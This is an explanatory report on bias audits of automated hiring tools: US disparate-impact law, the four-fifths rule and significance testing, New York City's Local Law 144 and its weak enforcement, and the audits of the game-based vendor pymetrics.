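# What audits of automated hiring tools show about overseeing LLM decision aids

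## How hiring tools screen applicants and how discrimination is measured

Automated hiring tools are programs that employers use to find, score, rank or filter job applicants. Some are little more than a questionnaire with a cut-off. Others are statistical models that a company has fitted to data about its past or current employees. More recently, employers have added large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to summarise résumés and suggest whom to interview. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that more than 90 percent of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms.

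A *screening tool* is any software that scores, ranks, summarises or filters applicants before or while a person considers them. A *vendor* builds and sells the tool, and an *employer* uses it to fill jobs. An *LLM decision aid* is a large language model whose score, summary or recommendation informs a decision that a person formally makes. Such aids are now used well beyond hiring, but hiring has a longer record with the usual safeguards. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires bias audits of some screening tools, and employers have for years assured applicants that a human makes the final decision.

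### One application, from advert to decision

Software can influence hiring before anyone applies. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed use algorithms to match adverts with people, a stage known as sourcing. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a policy paper from about 2021, warns that these algorithms can disadvantage young women when they distribute adverts for science and engineering jobs. Women who don't apply because they never see an advert will be missing from any later record of applicants.

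She does see it, and fills in a form in the insurer's applicant tracking system, the database that stores applications and moves them from step to step. A wrong answer to a screening question can end her application at that step. For Upturn's *Essential Work*, researchers applied online to 15 large employers of hourly workers around Washington, D.C., and found that many of these systems ran screening questions and psychometric tests automatically. The researchers could see every step that an applicant sees, but not how the employers ranked or scored anyone.

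Next, software extracts the job titles and qualifications from her résumé and scores them against the job description. She may then get a link to an online test or a recorded interview, which produces another score. If her scores are above the cutoff, she is shortlisted, and a recruiter opens her file, perhaps interviews her, and decides.

Bommasani and colleagues studied 1,746 positions, which drew an average of 2,404 applications each. At one minute per application, a recruiter would need 40 hours to review the applications for a single position. The researchers conclude that people cannot review them all, and that a person will probably never consider an applicant whom the tool does not recommend.

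A human can make the final decision in a hiring process even if software makes most of the rejections. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) review 40 representative works on recruitment AI. They record separately whether a system only recommends, whether a person makes the final decision, and whether software makes an intermediate or a final one. None of the 40 works establishes that software can safely make the final employment decision. Zhao and Wei also object to calling everything an "AI match score", because retrieving candidates, checking a stated requirement and recommending an interview are different decisions with different consequences.

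### What the tools do

Many résumé screeners are trained classifiers. The vendor collects examples of people whose outcomes it knows, such as employees with good and bad performance reviews, and fits a model to find which features go with the good outcome. The model scores each new applicant, and everyone above a cut-off passes. If managers at a firm underrated women, the classifier is trained on those ratings as if they measured merit accurately. Amazon discovered that its own résumé tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, as Brookings recounts. The public found out only some years later, from a Reuters reporter.

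Some employers assess applicants with short online games instead of résumés. The games measure traits such as processing speed or willingness to take risks, and a classifier compares each applicant's play with that of people already in the job (the vendor pymetrics used at least 50 current employees per role). Game records leave out résumé details that can indicate race or sex, such as a name or a women's softball team, but they can still contain features that differ between groups. A model can use those features even when the data has no field for race or sex.

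In a scored video interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera, and software transcribes the speech and scores the text. Speech recognition has performed worse for African American speakers, and transcription errors can then affect their scores. Some vendors, including HireVue and TalView, also analysed faces, which Brookings considered largely pseudoscientific.

An LLM decision aid needs no training on the employer's own records. Someone gives it an instruction, the job description and the résumé, and it returns a score, a ranking or a paragraph of reasons. Zhao and Wei describe LLMs that re-rank shortlists, explain how a candidate meets each criterion, and act as agents that search the open web for candidates. Working systems often keep their older keyword search and hard filters and add the LLM on top. A classifier of the kind that Bommasani and colleagues studied returns the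 same score for the same input every time, so an auditor with access can reproduce its scores. An LLM's answer can change with the wording of the instruction and, at common settings, from one run to the next.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and most arguments about bias audits depend on the difference between them. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, the grounds listed in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An example is a recruiter discarding résumés with Black-sounding names. *Disparate impact*, or *adverse impact*, means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

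The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case at trial now has three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

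An employer that finds a disparate impact cannot simply adjust the results by race, because doing so may be disparate treatment. New Haven, for example, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked a strong basis in evidence to believe it would lose a disparate-impact case.

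### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

Discrimination is usually measured by comparing *selection rates*, the share of each group's applicants whom a tool or employer advances. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio of 1 means parity. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 deserves scrutiny.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued together in August 1978 (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, 1978). The EEOC enforces federal employment discrimination law. Under the codified text it applies (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below four-fifths will "generally" count as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher one generally will not.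 A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

That section gives no formula for significance. The common choice, which Bommasani and colleagues also use, is the two-proportion z-test. Call the two selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$, the numbers of applicants $n_1$ and $n_2$, and the numbers selected $x_1$ and $x_2$. Then

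$$\hat{p} = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{n_1 + n_2}, \qquad z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for the two groups combined. The denominator is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had that same rate. When $z$ is at least 1.96 in absolute value, chance would produce a gap at least that large no more than about 5 percent of the time.

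Three invented pools show how the ratio and the test can come apart:

| Pool | Most selected group | Other group | Impact ratio | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 76 of 200 (38%) | 0.76 | 3.1 |
| Small | 50 of 100 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| Very large | 50,000 of 100,000 (50%) | 49,000 of 100,000 (49%) | 0.98 | 4.5 |

In the large pool, the pooled rate is 576/1,200, or 0.48, and the standard error is 0.0387. The gap of 0.12 is 3.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a thousand tries, so this pool fails both tests.

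The small pool has the worse ratio but the weaker evidence. Its pooled rate is 0.475 and its standard error is 0.122, so a gap of 0.15 gives a $z$ of only 1.2. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance more than one time in five. Selecting 8 people from the smaller group instead of 7 would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80, so an agency that relied on the ratio alone would pursue many small employers over a single hire. The very large pool has the opposite problem, because a difference of only one percentage point is highly statistically significant. Regulators therefore consider both the size of a difference and its statistical significance.

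Both figures also depend on which step they describe. Selection rates multiply across the steps of a hiring process. If a group faces a ratio of 0.9 at each of four steps, every step passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it with a ratio of about 0.66. A later step can also offset an earlier one. Under the "bottom line" provision of the Guidelines, federal agencies usually take no action over individual components if the total process for a job shows no adverse impact. A screening tool with a low ratio could therefore avoid federal action if recruiters offset the disparity at later steps.

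The Guidelines may not last. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how the existing requirements might apply to AI selection tools, but the agency removed it from its website in early 2025. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards race-based decisions. In its view, disparate-impact liability reaches only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to the Justice Department's summary, employers may use aptitude tests or criminal-record checks without fear of liability simply because groups' results differ.

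The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules effective July 31, a change with limited impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines through a final rule in November 2026, effective the following January, and the proposal had reached the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would not repeal the statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out, but employers would lose the official method for proving that a test is job related.

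### Three kinds of audit

A *bias audit* tests a screening tool for differences between groups. The name covers at least three quite different exercises.

An auditor can inspect the code and the process. The most limited inspections cover only the vendor's documentation, while the most thorough include source code, training data and the models themselves. Inspection can show which inputs a model uses and whether the vendor tests for group differences before release, but not what happens after the sale, when employers screen real applicants and choose their own cut-offs. The result also depends on which models the auditor examines, which Brookings notes may be one model, a random sample or all of them.

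Analysis of real outcomes uses records of who applied and who advanced. Only this kind of audit yields the impact ratio for actual applicants, and it needs data that employers and vendors hold. Those data can be incomplete. In the records that Bommasani and colleagues obtained, about 60 percent of applicants had not reported their race. The count also leaves out people whom the sourcing stage never reached. Auditors cannot tell from a low ratio alone what caused it, since the groups may differ in experience or in which jobs they apply for.

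*Paired-résumé tests* show whether a trait such as race or gender affects the response to an application. Researchers submit matched résumés that differ only in a signal of that trait, so any difference in response must come from the signal. Outsiders can run these tests without anyone's permission, but they see only whether the applicant gets a callback, not whether software or a recruiter made the decision. The method also requires an input that can carry the signal. Changing the name on a résumé, for example, can't show whether a tool that scores gameplay discriminates.

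Economists developed these tests on human recruiters, and their results are the baseline for judging any screening tool. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg drew callbacks 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.5 percent for equivalent résumés with names such as Lakisha and Jamal, an impact ratio of 0.67. A 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies, which Brookings cites, found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years.

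Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger test in 2022, with some 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 25 percent. The ratio of reply rates was roughly 0.92, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but with so many applications, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Because the résumés were designed to be equivalent, the gap is also evidence of disparate treatment, which the same ratio in an ordinary applicant pool would not be.

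Some of those companies presumably screened with software, so the baseline isn't purely human. But when Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. An applicant rejected by one company could apply to another and be judged afresh. That may no longer hold where many employers buy the same tool.

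### The person at the end of the pipeline

*Human in the loop* means that a person reviews or makes each decision that a system informs. The phrase covers both a recruiter who reads every application before looking at the score and one who clicks down a ranked list. It is doubtful that the phrase applies when the tool removes applicants before the recruiter sees them, because the recruiter can still reject a weak candidate the tool favoured but cannot consider a strong one it removed.

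*Nominal review* is formal human review in which the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change outcomes. Examples include a recruiter who must confirm three hundred recommendations by noon and one who sees an applicant's score but not the application.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect reviewers who have enough time, the full file and the authority to disagree, so fixing nominal review may not fix automation bias. Experimenters study it by giving people incorrect advice and counting how many follow it. At work, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so employers can more easily measure the *override rate*, the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reverse. A low rate is hard to interpret on its own, because recruiters may be trusting a good tool or may have stopped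 checking a bad one.

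## New York City's bias audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then spent more than a year writing the rules, postponed enforcement twice, and began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

An employer may not use an *automated employment decision tool*, the law's name for the screening tools it covers, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results online. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and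 Worker Protection's employer guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, but employers don't have to offer everyone a human alternative.

The audit consists mostly of calculating a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law does not require calculations for age or disability, and auditors may skip any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Auditors are supposed to use records of real applicants, which several employers may pool even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. If there are too few records, auditors may use test data, for which the department set no requirements. The city does not license or approve auditors. It only bars anyone who works for the employer or vendor, helped build or distribute the tool,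 or has a financial interest in either company.

The law places duties on employers and employment agencies that fill jobs based at a New York City office, including remote jobs attached to one, but not on software vendors, most of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. An employer is therefore responsible for software that it did not build and often cannot inspect. The law covers screening at any stage after a person applies, but not software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply.

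Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. According to the department's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", although other discrimination laws still apply. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

The penalties are small for a large company. The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* sets a fine of at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted separately. At one violation a day, the maximum is about $547,500 a year. Nobody has settled whether the fine applies per tool, per job posting or per applicant, and the total could be far larger if it applies per applicant.

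### How an employer leaves the law's scope

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The department's final rule gives that phrase three alternative meanings. A tool is covered if the employer

- relies solely on its simplified output (a score, tag, classification or ranking) and considers nothing else;
- uses that output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other; or
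- uses that output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an insurer combines a résumé score with a recruiter's rating and an interview. If the score counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the score outweighs every other criterion and the insurer needs an audit. If the insurer says all three count equally and the score never overrules anyone, it doesn't need one. The software is the same in both cases, and applicants cannot check the weights. Seeing the score first may also influence the recruiter's rating. The score would then count for more than its official third, but the insurer could still describe the three criteria as equal.

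An employer that rejects everyone below a cut-off score before a person looks at their applications has a much weaker claim that the law doesn't cover its tool, because it considers only the score at that step. Some employers seem to misread the definition in their own favour. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) found notices assuring applicants that the company does not rely *solely* on such tools, but that is not enough to exempt a tool from the law. They also found an employer that had published an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

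The definition was contested from the start. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, including auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it. One interviewee said the definition "creates huge loopholes", and people who knew the drafting process blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers.

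An employer therefore doesn't have to audit its tool if it says its recruiters weigh other factors at least as heavily as the score, and the law doesn't require it to show that they do. If their review is nominal, applicants are protected by neither an audit nor meaningful human review. The law also may not cover an LLM that writes a paragraph about each candidate without a score or ranking, even if recruiters follow it closely, because the paragraph may not count as a "simplified output."

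### What 155 students could find

Wright and colleagues studied what an ordinary job seeker would see of employers' compliance with the law. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. The list also included some leading internship providers and employers already known to have published audits. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked everything the students submitted and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

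| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. It is tempting to read these figures as a compliance rate of 5 percent or less, but Wright and colleagues explain why that would be wrong. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

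1. The employer does not use a covered tool.
2. It uses one but has never heard of the law.
3. It has decided that its tool is out of scope.
4. It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor.
5. It has an audit and is withholding it to reduce its legal risk.
6. It has an audit and notifies applicants by email or post instead of online.
7. It has posted the documents where people are unlikely to find them.

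When an employer has not published an audit report, outsiders cannot tell whether it is violating the law, for example by withholding a finished audit, or has no tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. They can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the others sent audit reports. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The sample may not represent employers of hourly workers, because companies that recruit Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

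Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for notices and 19 looking for audit reports, and they often ran out of time. Employers had put the documents in page footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable files, among privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Only 31 percent of the records that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports, even though the students had been trained and knew what they were looking for. A job seeker who found a report would see tables of rates and ratios with little explanation, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

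### What the published audits leave out

Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so there were only 13 distinct reports among the 18. Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, nine (about 2 percent) were below 0.8. On its face, this suggests that hiring software in New York almost always passes the four-fifths rule.

Wright and colleagues, drawing on interviews for the Groves study, report that people in the audit industry said many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These are impressions from people who see only their own clients, but if they are even roughly right, the published reports make the tools look better than they are as a group.

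The law gives employers a reason to withhold unfavorable audits. A published ratio below 0.8 is evidence for a discrimination claim, and neither the city nor the federal government protects employers that disclose one. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that a city fine is cheaper than a lawsuit. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact has weakened only the federal part of the legal risk. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took its report down before their study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

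The reports often omit small groups. Employers left out 20 percent of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups, under an exemption for groups that make up less than 2 percent of the audit data. The exemption avoids ratios based on only a few applicants, but the smallest groups may never appear in any audit, even when records pooled from several employers or years would include enough applicants to calculate their ratios.

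A larger collection of reports is less reassuring. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and position as a separate audit. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, which is a share of ratios, not audits. The 13 earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and a report with 29 ratios above 0.8 can still have one below it, which matters to people in the group concerned.

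Gerchick and colleagues also found that 83 percent of the audits lacked sex or race data for some applicants, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The researchers calculated how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the number of people selected from a group, $n$ the number known to have applied, and $x$ the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

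$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

In an invented audit, 90 of 200 Black applicants (45 percent) and 50 percent of white applicants advance, while another 50 applicants have not stated their race. The reported ratio is 0.90. If all 50 were Black and the tool advanced every one of them, the ratio would be 1.12. If it rejected them all, the Black applicants' rate would be 90/250, or 36 percent, and the ratio would be 0.72. Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios that the researchers could check might be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants are divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28 percent might still be below 0.8.

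About one in six reports used test data, which can reveal very little about real applicants. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and random scores can be expected to show no bias. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Both practices are possible because the department allows test data without setting any standard for it.

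### Why the median hides a gap at the top

Many tools return a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the city's rule replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group's applicants who score above the median of everyone in the audit data:

$$\text{scoring rate} = \frac{\text{applicants in the group scoring above the median}}{\text{all applicants in the group}}$$

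The impact ratio then compares scoring rates instead of selection rates. An earlier version of the rule used the average, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that the change to the median caused delays and extra work.

An auditor can calculate the median score without knowing any employer's cut-off, but few employers advance half of their applicants. For the average position that Bommasani and colleagues studied, a cut-off at the median would leave the recruiter with about 1,200 people. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cut-off for this reason.

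An example shows how much it can matter. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, that their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that A's average is 0.25 standard deviations higher. The gap is small, and the two curves overlap by about 90 percent. Put A's average at 0.125 and B's at −0.125, so that the median of all applicants is 0. Writing $\Phi$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, the scoring rates are

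$$\Phi(0.125) \approx 0.550 \quad\text{for A}, \qquad \Phi(-0.125) \approx 0.450 \quad\text{for B}$$

The impact ratio is 0.450/0.550, or 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. Now suppose that the employer advances only the top 10 percent of all applicants. The cut-off $c$ must satisfy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1-\Phi(c-0.125)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1-\Phi(c+0.125)\big] = 0.10$$

which gives $c \approx 1.29$. About 12.2 percent of group A and 7.8 percent of group B score above it, so the ratio is 0.64. The same calculation for other cut-offs gives:

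| Employer advances | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 0.95 |
| Top 50% (the city's rule) | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| Top 25% | 29.0% | 21.1% | 0.73 |
| Top 10% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |
| Top 2% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.54 |

A small difference in averages has little effect in the middle of the distribution, where both groups have many people, but a large effect at the top, where group B has relatively fewer. Real scores are not perfectly normal, and an employer that rejects only the weakest tenth would have a better ratio than the audit reports. But the more applicants compete for each job, the more a median-based audit is likely to understate the disparity. The employer could publish a ratio of 0.82 in full compliance with the rule while the ratio in its actual hiring was 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole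 range of scores, which auditors could do with the data they already need to calculate the median.

### Two years of enforcement

The department relied on complaints. Its guidance asks people who complain to describe the job posting, give the name and type of the tool, and explain the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer has published nothing will rarely know what the tool is called or whether the employer used one, so the employers that disclose the least are the hardest to complain about. When Wright and colleagues published their study in 2024, they knew of no complaints.

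The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with the law firm's.

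The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. Department staff had not followed their own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has tested the potential violations in a hearing, but the difference between the two counts suggests that the department was mainly checking whether a report existed.

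All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Checking those companies cannot uncover an employer that uses a covered tool but has posted nothing. The department would have to search for such employers proactively, and accounts differ on whether it can. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, while according to Timko and Schmidt's summary, the Comptroller's audit treats proactive enforcement as permitted but rarely used.

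The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Under null compliance, a lack of evidence is to be expected whether or not violations are common. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, monitor the yearly audit deadline, consult the technology office, and use interviews and tool demonstrations when investigating. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it said it might review some of them.

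These promises should improve the handling of complaints and of reports that are already public, but they do little about missing reports. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the 2023 rule and guidance and invited the public to complain online. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. In an August note to employers, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed the Comptroller's audit, then eight months old, among three developments they should know about.

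### An audit market and some public data

The law's defenders can point to real effects. There was hardly a market for this kind of audit before, and by late 2024 Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms that had examined tools from 22 vendors. One interviewee in the Groves study called the law "the first pancake", meaning a poor first attempt that has to come before better ones. Another, an auditor, said that clients had begun to discuss responsible AI and write down how their systems worked. According to this auditor, clients first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data but eventually accepted the result. An employer that goes through this process learns something about its tool, even if the public never sees the report.

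The interviews also raise doubts about the independence and quality of audits. Some interviewees thought that advising a client on how to fix a tool was part of the job, while others thought it disqualified an auditor. Some early audits came from another department of the same employer, which the city's guidance rules out. Vendors often resisted handing over data, and several auditors had to work around non-disclosure agreements. The guidance forbids auditors to guess applicants' sex or race, but interviewees said this still happens, often from names. One client with no data on sex had assumed a 50/50 split. One auditor noted that the guidance gives so little detail about sampling that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

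Gerchick and colleagues have put the results of all 116 audits into an open dataset. Without the law, there would have been almost nothing to collect. The dataset is useful for studying how companies carry out and publish audits, but much less useful for finding out whether hiring software discriminates, because employers chose which audits to publish. It also cannot be used to tell whether the software is improving. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same address, and some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. For 62 percent of the audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool had screened for.

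The law may have had its largest effect on employers that gave the tools up. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some New York employers avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. This is consistent with the company that told Wright and colleagues it avoided such tools for New York jobs. Whether applicants are better off depends on what replaced the software. Human recruiters discriminate too, but the law does not require anyone to publish impact ratios for them, so an applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.85 cannot know whether the recruiters would do better.

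The audit market and the dataset are reasons to repair the law rather than repeal it, and the two research teams largely agree on how. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to file a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency to publish all the audits in one place. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it carries. A public register would make audits easy to find, but without the broader coverage an employer could still stay off it by saying that its recruiters weigh other factors. With both changes, an employer known to use a covered tool and missing from the register would be in violation.

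## One vendor audited twice: pymetrics

Employers choose which of New York's bias audits the public can read, so the published reports are a poor guide to how hiring tools treat applicants in general. The vendor pymetrics, which screens applicants with short online games, has given outsiders much more access. In 2020 it opened its code to computer scientists at Northeastern University, who concluded that it passed their audit. It later gave a second team its records of 4.2 million real applications, and in 2026 that team reported adverse impact against Black or Asian applicants in dozens of jobs.

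### From games to a recommendation

An applicant to an employer that uses pymetrics plays 12 games on the pymetrics website or app, or 16 if the employer has added a newer set on numerical and logical reasoning. The games come from published psychology experiments and can't be won or lost. One uses balloons to measure how much risk a player will take. The software converts the applicant's play into numbers called features (64 in the code that the Northeastern team saw). The applicant can then answer an optional survey about sex and race.

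The company builds its models for particular roles, in five steps:

1. A pymetrics analyst asks the employer what the job involves and how it judges performance.
2. At least 50 current employees in the role, normally the better performers, play the games. Their results are the positive examples.
3. The company draws a comparison group from its database of past players, and a classifier learns to tell the employees from the comparison group.
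4. A data scientist tests the model on a third group, usually more than 10,000 past players who have stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group. If the least successful group passes at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful, the data scientist retrains the model with a different combination of features. If no combination passes, pymetrics releases no model.
5. The company releases the most predictive model that passes. It gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend".

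The classifier has no examples of people who did the job badly. A high score means an applicant plays like the firm's successful employees and unlike the average past player. Some employers split the recommended applicants into two bands, or sort everyone into five, but pymetrics uses the 0.5 cutoff when it publishes results.

### The 2020 code audit

Christo Wilson led the Northeastern team. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) calls the work a "cooperative audit" because pymetrics knew about it and gave the auditors access that outsiders normally lack.

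The company also paid for the audit, through a grant to the university. All of the money arrived before the auditors delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not make payment depend on the result. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable findings after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson signed an agreement not to work for a competitor, which he published with the contract and the budget on his web page, *Algorithm Audits*. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli, though the paper states that they did not write or change the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote the original report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, but removed its section on model training at the company's request.

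Despite these precautions, Ryan Carrier called reports like this one "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), because no independent standard governs them. His organisation, ForHumanity, offers a certification course for auditors.

The auditors received eight notebooks, documents that combine code with its output. One was the blank template that pymetrics data scientists fill in for each client. The company picked five at random from the previous six months of client work and added one from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. The eighth came with the full data used to build and test its model, and the auditors spent most of their time on that notebook. They also watched a data scientist build and release a model to check that the code they had seen was the code in use.

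The auditors investigated five questions, which they had not disclosed to pymetrics in advance. First, they found that the code carried out the four-fifths test correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups. Second, they found that the models did not use race or sex as an input.

For the third, the auditors tried to make the system release a biased model by feeding it invented employee data. Some of this data over-represented white men, as data from a client with a homogeneous workforce might. Every attempt failed, because the software either could not produce a model that passed the test or produced one that did after retraining.

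The fourth question was whether human error could defeat the safeguards. The software allowed data scientists to upload untested models. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The fifth concerned the assumptions behind the data, and here the auditors found a flaw. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps than others, and the median was the worst of the seven filling methods the auditors compared at reproducing the true values. The auditors then retested the one model for which they had full data, filling the gaps in the test data with each method. The model still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

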